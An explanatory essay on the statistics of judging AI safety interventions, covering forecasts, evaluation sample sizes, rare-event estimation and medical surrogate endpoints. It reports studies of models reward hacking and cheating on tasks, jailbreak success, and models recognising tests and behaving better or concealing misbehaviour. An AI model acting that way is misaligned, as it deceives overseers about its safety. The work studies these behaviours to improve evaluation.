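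| Estimate of the catastrophe's probability | Now | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Skeptic | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The concerned participant gave a "yes" a 31.5% chance and the skeptic gave it 15%, for a compromise of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic measure, the question should remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement.

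A "yes" would alarm the concerned participant and widen the gap between the pair, while a "no" would reassure them and narrow it. Even the expected one-point narrowing depends on the two people disagreeing about how likely the event is. Coherent forecasters expect their own estimates to stay the same on average, because otherwise they should change them now. So if both had given the event the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points.

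The two groups valued different questions because they had different reasons for their estimates. Many skeptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that AI would not seek power by default. They expected to learn most from progress in lethal technologies and from real cases of AI misbehaving. The concerned group expected to learn most from questions about alignment, such as whether researchers would find a solution that should work in theory. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples.

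Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the median skeptic, learning whether superforecasters had raised their estimates to at least 5% was worth 1.15% of the maximum. For the median concerned participant, learning whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates was worth 2.43%, but it was worth nothing to the median skeptic. In the median pair, the concerned participant would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to about 34% if they did not, while the skeptic would stay near zero either way. Both thought the researchers probably would not, so they should expect the answer to widen their disagreement.

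Individual participants had better questions than these group medians suggest. Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's single most informative question and found a median of 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because participants spent ten minutes or less on most of the forecasts, and the highest-scoring of more than 30 rough answers tends to be one with a large error that raised its score.

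A question's wording also affects how much it can reveal. Both groups thought it was important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. But when the question asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples by 2030, the median person in each group expected to learn nothing from the answer. One participant said that such examples would be easy to produce, and another said that the answer would depend entirely on who judged them.

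### What has happened since

Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, so it is too early to score them as a set, but one has probably come true in substance. The median forecast that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the skeptics, and AI has since solved one of the Millennium Problems. Both groups thought the event unlikely, but their conditional forecasts imply that it should barely change their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. The concerned group's median risk was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it did not, and the skeptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%.

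Calculations of the value of information also assume that people will change their forecasts as they say they will, and there are already signs that they may not. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates substantially within weeks as policymakers began to pay attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. In the surveys of biological risk, by contrast, experts expected risk to rise fivefold once language models matched virologists, but a later panel's forecasts did not show this increase.

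### The level of risk and the effect of an intervention

If forecasters predicted their own reactions perfectly, the answer to a question with a high value of information would reveal a lot about whether the catastrophe will happen, but it might reveal nothing about Δ. A metric is level-informative if it shows how high the risk is. It is effect-informative if it shows how much an intervention changed the risk, which it can do only if the intervention moves the metric.

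The question about extinction-level pathogens is level-informative. It asks whether specialists believe that someone could create such a pathogen within 70 years for less than $5 million. Suppose an AI company trains its models to refuse to help with pathogens, and this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%, as in the running example. The training would almost certainly not affect the specialists' answer, which depends on biology and the cost of laboratory work. Learning their answer could change everyone's estimate of the risk without showing whether the training helped.

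For a law on screening DNA orders, an effect-informative metric would be the share of dangerous orders that suppliers fill without checking the customer. The law is meant to lower that share, so comparing the share with and without the law would show whether the law works as intended. The share would be a much weaker indicator of the overall risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic and whether they have the skill.

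The earlier example shows how the two kinds of information fit together. The risk is 5% if the early event happens and 0.56% if it does not, a gap of 4.44 percentage points. If the event itself causes that gap, and the intervention affects the catastrophe only by making the event less likely, then

Δ = (change in the probability of the event) × 4.44 points.

To lower the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the intervention would have to lower the event's probability from 10% to 7.75%. If it works in some other way and leaves that probability at 10%, watching for the event cannot reveal the intervention's effect, however informative the event is about the level of risk.

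A perfect test would show whether the intervention lowers the risk to 0.9% or leaves it at 1%. The table compares this test with the early event, assuming that the two possibilities seem equally likely beforehand and that the intervention does not affect the event.

| What we learn | Uncertainty removed about the catastrophe | Uncertainty removed about whether the intervention works |
|---|---|---|
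| Whether the early event happens | 9.3% | 0% |
| The result of the perfect test | 0.025% | 100% |

Anyone who ranked questions by how much they reveal about the catastrophe would discard the perfect test, because it scores about the same as the lowest-rated interview question in the superforecasters' survey. That question, which asked whether AI systems would buy goods and services by themselves, scored 0.02% of the maximum.

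For the same reason, a low score does not show that an intervention is useless. One question in the adversarial collaboration asked whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release. The median person in each group expected to learn nothing from the answer, and the concerned group's median risk was 21% either way. Rounding to a whole number would hide a benefit of 0.1 percentage points. The bad news that AI had become alarming enough for the government to act could also offset a larger benefit.

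Early questions that are informative about the level of risk can still help show how much an intervention is worth. Suppose an intervention cuts the risk by a tenth at any level. If the early event happens and raises the risk to 5%, the intervention removes 0.5 percentage points. If the event does not happen and the risk is 0.56%, it removes only 0.056 points. The estimated benefit is therefore about nine times larger if the event happens. Estimating the one-tenth reduction would require evidence about the intervention itself.

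## What safety evaluations have the power to detect

Tests of AI systems can provide evidence about an intervention itself. In a safety evaluation, researchers give a model a set of prompts or tasks and count how often it does something its developers want to prevent, such as explaining how to grow a pathogen or cheating on a programming task. A company that has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests can test it with and without that training and calculate the difference between the two rates. Researchers can copy a model, which they cannot do with the world, so they can observe thousands of comparable cases with the training and thousands without it.

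Safety evaluations measure an effect on the rate of a behaviour, and how that rate relates to catastrophic risk is a separate question. Even detecting a change in the rate often takes much larger tests than those commonly used.

### What the measured rate depends on

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to produce the behaviour (the elicitation procedure), score the answers and sample, and on what kind of attacker they assume. Changing any of these testing choices can change the rate while the model stays the same.

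The wording of a single phrase can change an evaluation's result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's model Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability", with a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition saying that the model's own ability meant its own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts.

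Whether a model cheats also depends on what it has already seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. In the first round, before any teammate had submitted work, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. An estimate of an intervention's effect on cheating therefore has to specify the conditions it applies to.

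Scoring also introduces errors. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks and uses a program to detect when the model exploits them. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of cheating that its AI tool found in old test records, but the tool could have missed others. If a tool misses a fifth of the cases both with and without an intervention, the measured relative effect is correct but the measured absolute effect is a fifth too small. If the intervention teaches the model to cheat less visibly, the measured rate of cheating will fall even if the model cheats as often as before.

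Cheating can also distort tests of what a model can do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a difficult task may appear to have a skill it lacks.

### How many prompts it takes

The sample-size formula for comparing worlds also works for prompts. Kaur used the same arithmetic to calculate how likely each of eight widely used test suites would be to detect an intervention that halves a 1% harm rate. For 80% power, a suite needs about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, or 4,670 with a two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction. None of the eight suites is that large. The last column of the table below uses the same one-sided test for a fall of a tenth, as in the running example.

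| Test suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 6% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 7% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 9% |

The figures in the last column are only slightly above the 5% false positive rate. Even if the intervention eliminated every harmful answer, a test on AdvBench would often fail to detect the effect. With 520 prompts and a 1% harm rate, we expect about five harmful answers without the intervention. An exact test would need at least five without it and none with it to reach significance, which would happen only about 60% of the time.

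These figures describe the suites' size, not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and not all of the suites measure harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that a model should answer, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. If the harm rate is 8% instead of 1%, four of the eight suites have enough power to detect a halving of that rate.

False alarms raise the number of prompts needed to detect a change. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a drop in the true rate from 1% to 0.5% shows up as a drop in the measured rate from about 2% to 1.5%. The number of prompts needed per model then rises from 3,679 to about 8,600.

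Giving both models the same prompts can lower the number considerably, because only the prompts on which they differ affect the comparison. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the model without the intervention gives a harmful answer, and c the share on which only the model with it does. For 80% power in a two-sided test, the number of prompts is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

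If the harm rate falls from 1% to 0.9% and the two models fail on unrelated prompts, n is 148,000, the same as the number of worlds per group in the running example. If the intervention instead fixes a tenth of the failures and causes no new ones, b is 0.1%, c is zero, and n is only about 7,800.

Real models fall short of this best case because their answers vary from run to run. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained model twice on the same 200 maths problems, with the model set to choose the most likely next word every time. On the second run, it went from right to wrong on nine problems and from wrong to right on six. Most such changes came from the way servers process many requests at once, but 2% of verdicts changed even when the requests ran one at a time. Any laboratory can make this comparison to measure how large an effect its tests show when the model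 hasn't changed.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

Sampling several answers to each prompt is cheaper than writing new prompts, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. So do answers to prompts built from the same template. If answers come in clusters of m, and any two in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153. As m grows, the value of each cluster approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ independent answers.

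Published results often omit the data needed for this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which counted four of 328 prompts as producing a harmful response. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Nobody outside the company can calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

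Xu and colleagues show that testing on too few prompts can produce a false finding. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on its own answers to maths problems and checked whether it still refused harmful requests. On ten prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points, in line with earlier reports that such training erodes safety. But that was a difference of only one refusal, and the fall disappeared with 50 prompts.

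The larger test could not have settled the question either. It sampled four answers to each of the 50 prompts, but the answers were so similar that the 200 provided only as much information as 71 to 111 independent ones. Its minimum detectable effect was about 11 points. Xu and colleagues ran it three times on the same stored models, and for one training method the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant, and a team that had run only that test could have published it. Xu and colleagues concluded only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

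More answers per prompt would have helped little, because answers to the same prompt were correlated. At the correlations found, unlimited answers to the 50 prompts would be worth about 80 to 190 independent answers. The minimum detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a one-point change would take about 6,000 prompts.

The same limit applies to tests of AI agents, which often use elaborate scenarios that are expensive to write. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, scores models on how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and would score 4% again after a thousand more runs of each scenario. But with 25 different scenarios of the same kind, it might have scored 0% or 8%. The scenario scores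 have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error of their average is 20/√25, or 4 points, and only more scenarios can reduce it.

Actual scores on the tracker are also imprecise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. Two models with standard errors that large, tested on separate scenarios, would have to differ by 6.7 points for an 80% chance of detection. To detect a 10% relative drop from 4.1%, Gray Swan would need about 6,600 scenarios per model, or fewer if both models faced the same ones.

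The tracker easily distinguishes GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. More runs could also show precisely whether an intervention reduces cheating in these 25 scenarios, but they would provide little evidence about its effect in situations the scenarios don't cover.

### What a clean result is worth

Companies often report that a model gave no harmful answers at all. To see how much this should reassure anyone, suppose that an unsafe model gives harmful answers at a rate u and a safe one at a lower rate s. If the answers are independent, the unsafe model gets through n prompts without a harmful answer with probability (1 − u)^n, and the safe model with probability (1 − s)^n. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

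[(1 − u) / (1 − s)]^n.

The table applies this to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, starting from a 50% prior probability that the model is safe.

| Unsafe rate | Safe rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Belief that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to | Chance that a safe model gives a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.59 | 37% | 0.9% |
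| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 97% |

In the first row, a clean result is strong evidence that the model is safe, but even the safe model would produce one only 7% of the time. In the last row, both models nearly always produce a clean result, so it barely helps to tell them apart. For rare harms, which are usually the ones that could be catastrophic, a clean result is the most likely outcome and the least informative.

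Whether a single harmful answer suggests that a model is unsafe also depends on how often unsafe and safe models give harmful answers. If the rates are 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for a safe one, one harmful answer in 520 multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, which is stronger evidence than a clean result, with no harmful answers, would be. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one harmful answer is evidence that the model is safe, because an unsafe model would give about five on average. Kaur calculates that, in a test of 520 answers where the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful answer whenever the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%.

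A clean result always gives an upper bound on the harm rate. By the rule of three, 520 clean answers put the rate below about 0.57%, with 95% confidence, for prompts like those in the test. Suppose an unsafe model has twice the harm rate of a safe one. Reducing the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of ten then takes 458 clean answers if the unsafe rate is 1%, about 46,000 if it is 0.01%, and about 460,000 if it is 0.001%. If the safe rate were only a tenth lower than the unsafe rate, each number would be about five times as large.

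### Attacks that tell safe models from unsafe ones

In red teaming, testers attack a model and adapt to its answers instead of working through a fixed list of prompts. Teams usually report an attack success rate. Kaur argues that this is the wrong number, because the evidence from a failed attack depends on how much its chance of failing differs between safe and unsafe models. The formula for a clean result still applies, with u and s now as the attack's success rates against unsafe and safe models.

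| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Likelihood ratio after one failed campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The success rates are hypothetical. All three attacks break unsafe models 90% of the time, but one failure of the first attack is stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the second, and failures of the third are no evidence of safety. If a test with a fixed list of prompts drew harmful answers from unsafe models 0.1% of the time and from safe models 0.05% of the time, it would need about 4,400 harmless answers to match the evidence from one failure of the first attack.

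Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because the attacker chooses each message based on the answers to earlier ones. Testers also need evidence for both success rates. They can estimate u by attacking a model that they know has the dangerous ability, but Kaur found that laboratories almost never publish the result. Estimating s is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe.

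Strong attacks can also make an intervention's effect easier to detect. If an intervention lowers an attack's success rate from 90% to 81%, a 10% relative reduction, about 240 independent campaigns against each model would give 80% power to detect the change. Applying this result to ordinary misuse requires the further assumption that the intervention would reduce it by the same proportion.

### Estimating behaviours too rare to observe

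If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, even a large test may never produce it. Measuring its rate to within 10% by direct sampling takes about ten million answers, and detecting a 10% fall in that rate with 80% power takes about 150 million per model. Several methods need far fewer answers, but each relies on an assumption about cases it does not observe.

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. Engineers have long used it to estimate how often structures fail. It needs a score that shows how close each case comes to failure, and works as follows:

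1. Draw, say, 20,000 cases at random and find the score that only the top 10% exceed.
2. Starting from those top cases, make small random changes and keep only the results that stay above that score, until there are 20,000 new cases.
3. Find the score that the top 10% of the new cases exceed, and repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure.
4. Multiply the shares from all the levels.

Five levels with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Estimating it this way takes about 100,000 cases instead of ten million. If the cases at each level were independent, about 320,000 per model would be enough to detect a fall of a tenth in that probability, but each new case is a modified copy of an old one, so the number needed is higher.

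A good score is hard to find. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from labelled examples of failures and normal cases, using a neural network's internal representation of each. On a task where slightly altered images of handwritten digits fool a classifier, direct sampling gave an average failure rate of 0.403%, the *SCARCE* method about 0.40%, and a conventional version of splitting 0.96%.

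They then applied the method to jailbreaks of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For language models, their score identifies a suspicious region instead of the jailbreaks themselves, so they correct the estimate with labelled data:

P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are jailbreaks and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score highly. The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values themselves were uncertain by about 28%. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack and kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. Refitting the correction brought it down to 2.9%.

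The method therefore assumes that failures look alike to the scoring network and that future failures will resemble the labelled ones. A safety intervention could break the second assumption by changing how the model fails, so the correction would need refitting to the changed model, using examples of its hard-to-find failures. The experiment also assumed that jailbreaks were rare. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and Wang and colleagues multiplied that rate by an assumed share of users who are attackers, as low as one in 1,000. Their mathematical guarantee is that, at 95% confidence, an estimate will not exceed the target probability by more than a factor of 20. It does not limit underestimates, which are more dangerous.

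Another approach extrapolates from the test queries most likely to elicit the behaviour in question. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with that behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, but the highest value in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. They fit a curve to the highest values and extend it to the much larger number of queries the model will receive after release.

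Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. If the pattern continues, one in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%. A model that receives 100,000 queries then has a 63% chance of receiving at least one of these dangerous queries. Small errors in the curve can greatly change the forecast. If each tenfold rise in elicitation probability beyond the test data makes queries 12 times rarer instead of 10 times, the dangerous queries are 31% rarer than forecast. That error is about three times as large as a 10% reduction.

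The forecast also assumes that as people send the model more queries, the kind of query will stay the same. Jones and colleagues say that they studied changes only in the number of queries, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar method on 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals), using 30% of them to forecast the risk from the other 70%. Both parts came from the same pool, so the test could not show how well the method works on new kinds of query.

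A more ambitious idea is to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output from a model's internal workings, without having to find any harmful answers. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats the model and a detector of catastrophic outputs as one network that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. It describes the possible inputs with a probability distribution, such as a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). It then approximates the distribution of each layer's outputs in turn, which leads to an estimate of the probability that the network returns 1.

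In the organisation's simplest example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by sampling. If instead one kind of input activated all 20 together and made up a millionth of all inputs, the probability would be at least one in a million. Gaussian approximations can be similarly misleading, because they may fit typical activations well but extreme ones badly.

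The Alignment Research Center says that its methods have not yet beaten importance sampling, which draws dangerous-looking inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling. It also does not yet know how to build the catastrophe detector that the calculation requires. For now, the approach cannot measure the effect of an intervention on a model in use.

### Models that recognise a test

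The calculations so far assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. But a model may notice that a situation is artificial and behave better in it, either because it is hiding something or because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

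This produces a bias that adding prompts cannot remove. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts in ordinary use, recognises 90% of test prompts as tests, and never gives harmful answers to those. Its measured harm rate is then 0.1%.

If an intervention halves the harm rate in ordinary use and leaves recognition unchanged, the measured rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The relative effect is correct, but the absolute effect is ten times too small. If the intervention instead does nothing in ordinary use and raises recognition from 90% to 91%, the measured rate falls from 0.1% to 0.09%. This is the same relative reduction as in the running example, even though the model is no safer than before.

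Recognition also limits what a clean result can show. If there is a 90% chance that an unsafe model recognises the whole test and behaves well throughout, the probability of a clean result from an unsafe model is at least 90%. The likelihood ratio for a clean result, unsafe versus safe, therefore cannot fall below 0.9, however many prompts the test has. Attacking a model known to be unsafe does not solve the problem if that model is worse at recognising tests than the one being evaluated.

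The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect models that hide their intentions by estimating very small probabilities. Such a model would probably mistake a test for reality occasionally, so its chance of misbehaving in tests should be higher than a harmless model's. Detecting that difference would require reliably estimating a probability too small for ordinary testing to measure.

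## When a metric can stand in for the outcome

A company that finds its model giving fewer harmful answers still has to work out what that implies for the risk of a catastrophe. Doctors face the same problem when they judge a drug by blood pressure or tumour scans, which they do because waiting for deaths would take years and require many more patients. Statisticians call a metric that replaces the outcome a surrogate. Medical researchers have learned a lot about when surrogates mislead, because they can usually count the deaths in the end.

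### The arrhythmia trial

Heart attack survivors who have premature heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Drugs can suppress the extra beats, but according to *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether this saved lives. The paper gave the first results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which recruited survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

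Enrolment began at 27 centres in June 1987, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Veeva's copy of the registry entry. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to see who responded. They then randomly assigned 1,727 responders to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. Everyone who received a drug in the randomised phase had therefore already improved on the metric.

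The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* recounts that the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data in April 1989 and was surprised by the deaths among patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of ten months, and the table also shows their causes.

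| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed premature beats but more than doubled the risk of death. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not give either drug to patients like these, even though both may suppress the arrhythmia at first.

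The trial could detect the harm because the increase in deaths was large, at 4.8 percentage points. If the drugs had raised the risk of death by a tenth, from 3.5% to 3.85%, a trial would have needed about 45,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Doctors might then have kept prescribing the drugs because patients' heart traces looked better.

### Prentice's criterion

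In the year the trial dropped the two drugs, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A metric is a surrogate for an outcome if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the metric is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write this as

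f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T),

where S is the metric, T the true outcome, Z the treatment and f a probability distribution. In other words, the treatment changes the metric exactly when it changes the outcome.

Checking the definition directly would take many trials, so Prentice also gave conditions that researchers can check in a single one. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the main two are

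P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S) and P(T | S) ≠ P(T).

A metric can stand in for the outcome only if it predicts the outcome and, once we know the metric, knowing who got the treatment doesn't improve the prediction. Any effect of the treatment on the outcome must therefore go through the metric.

The early event described above leaves the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it happens and 0.56% if it does not. Lowering the event's probability from 10% to 7.75% produces the fall in the running example only if the intervention leaves those two risks unchanged. If the intervention also raised the risk without the event to 0.66%, the overall risk would still be 1%, and someone who looked only at the event's probability would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reduced the risk.

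Detecting that small rise with 80% power would take about 81,000 worlds without the event in each group, so checking that the metric is a good surrogate is about as hard as measuring the intervention's effect on the catastrophe.

Prentice stressed that a metric can be a surrogate for an outcome when researchers compare one kind of treatment but not another. Smoking histories might stand in for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes to prevent the disease, but not in a comparison of preventive drugs. Similarly, a model's refusal rate might help to compare two kinds of refusal training. It would be useless for judging identity checks on customers, which could stop attackers without changing the refusal rate.

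### The share of an effect that a metric explains

Researchers usually test Prentice's criterion by adjusting for the metric and checking whether the treatment still has a significant effect on the outcome. A small study can easily pass this test, because it has too little power to find the remaining effect. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, suggested estimating how much of the effect the metric explains:

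proportion explained = 1 − β_S / β,

where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S is what remains of it after adjusting for the metric. A perfect surrogate would explain 100%.

Freedman and colleagues applied the formula to a trial that gave 3,806 men with high cholesterol either a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. About 6.9% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% of those on placebo. The drug's effect on the log odds was −0.261, or −0.131 after adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year. Cholesterol therefore explained an estimated 1 − 0.131/0.261, or 50%, of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 591%, which they considered too wide to be useful.

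The interval was so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. Under favourable assumptions, a metric that explains all of such an effect has a 39% chance of passing a test of whether it explains more than half. The chance rises to 92% when the effect is four times its standard error. Reaching that ratio in the running example would take about 300,000 worlds per group, twice as many as are needed to detect the effect on the catastrophe.

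The "proportion" of a treatment's effect that a metric explains can also exceed 100%. In two ovarian cancer trials, Buyse and colleagues estimated that the time until the disease progressed explained 134% of the treatment's effect on survival. After they adjusted for progression, the estimated effect of the treatment changed sign.

### Sorting worlds by how the metric would respond

Adjusting for a metric creates another problem, because the treatment has already affected which patients have which value of it. Suppose an intervention prevents only the mildest early events, those with a 2% risk of leading to catastrophe. The remaining events are more dangerous on average, so the risk of catastrophe after an event rises from 5% to 5.9%. Prentice's criterion fails, even though the intervention has not made any world more dangerous. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox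 Risk* notes that later researchers, for related reasons, held that the criterion does not support causal claims.

*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reviews principal stratification, an alternative that Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002. It gives each case two values of the metric, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and groups cases that share the same pair. The treatment cannot change which group a case belongs to, so comparing outcomes within a group shows a causal effect.

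The table shows these groups for 40,000 worlds, using the running example and assuming that the intervention works only by preventing the early event.

| Does the early event happen? | Worlds | Catastrophes without the intervention | Catastrophes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with or without the intervention | 3,100 | 155 | 155 |
| Only without it | 900 | 45 | 5 |
| No, with or without it | 36,000 | 200 | 200 |
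| Total | 40,000 | 400 | 360 |

All 40 averted catastrophes are in the 900 worlds where the intervention changes the metric. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that if a metric is a good surrogate, the intervention should have little or no effect on the outcome where it leaves the metric unchanged, and some effect where it changes the metric.

Researchers can see only one of the two values for each case. A world with the intervention and no early event could belong to the group of 900 or the group of 36,000. Estimating the effect within each group therefore requires further assumptions.

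### When a better metric means a worse outcome

*Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that a treatment can improve a metric, and improving the metric can improve the outcome, while the treatment still makes the outcome worse. This is called the surrogate paradox, and it can occur even when the metric satisfies the statistical or the principal-stratification definition of a surrogate.

In 2013, Tyler VanderWeele set out conditions that rule out the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* rephrases them as three questions, and if the answer to each is "probably not", we can be more confident in the metric. The questions are easy to apply to an AI company that trains its models to cheat less in the hope of preventing catastrophes.

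- **Might the treatment harm the outcome without going through the metric?** Training against cheating might also teach models to hide other misbehaviour. If less cheating lowers the risk by 0.1 points and better concealment raises it by 0.15, the training increases the risk by 0.05 points.
- **Might something else explain why the metric and the outcome go together?** Suppose careless companies have models that cheat 10% of the time and a 2% risk of a catastrophe, while careful companies have models that cheat 2% of the time and a 0.2% risk. If a careless company trains its model to cheat only 2% of the time but remains careless, its risk stays at 2%. Any harmful side effect of the training would then make matters worse.
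- **Might the treatment change the metric in different cases from those in which the metric affects the outcome?** Suppose that, out of 10,000 worlds, the training prevents an incident in 300 where it would have been harmless and causes one in 20 where it leads to a catastrophe. There are 280 fewer incidents and 20 more catastrophes, so the risk rises by 0.2 points.

The arrhythmia drugs could have failed in more than one of these ways. Premature beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not have repaired the damage. The drugs may also have had another effect that harmed the heart. The investigators could not identify the mechanism, but because they had counted the deaths, they could stop the drugs without knowing it.

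### Effects across many trials

A single trial provides one effect on the metric and one on the outcome, which is too little to show how the two effects vary together. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues therefore combined many trials. For patient j in trial i, their model is

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij,

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij.

Here α_i is the treatment's effect on the metric in that trial and β_i is its effect on the outcome. The μ terms are the averages without the treatment, and the ε terms are the differences between patients that the treatment does not explain.

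Individual-level association is the correlation between the two ε terms. It shows whether patients who do better on the metric also tend to do better on the outcome. Trial-level association is the correlation between α_i and β_i across trials. It shows whether treatments that improve the metric more also improve the outcome more. A metric used to choose between safety interventions needs trial-level association.

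A metric can track the outcome across individuals even when an intervention's effect on the metric is a poor guide to its effect on the outcome. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) cites a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, but a treatment's effect on tumour shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival.

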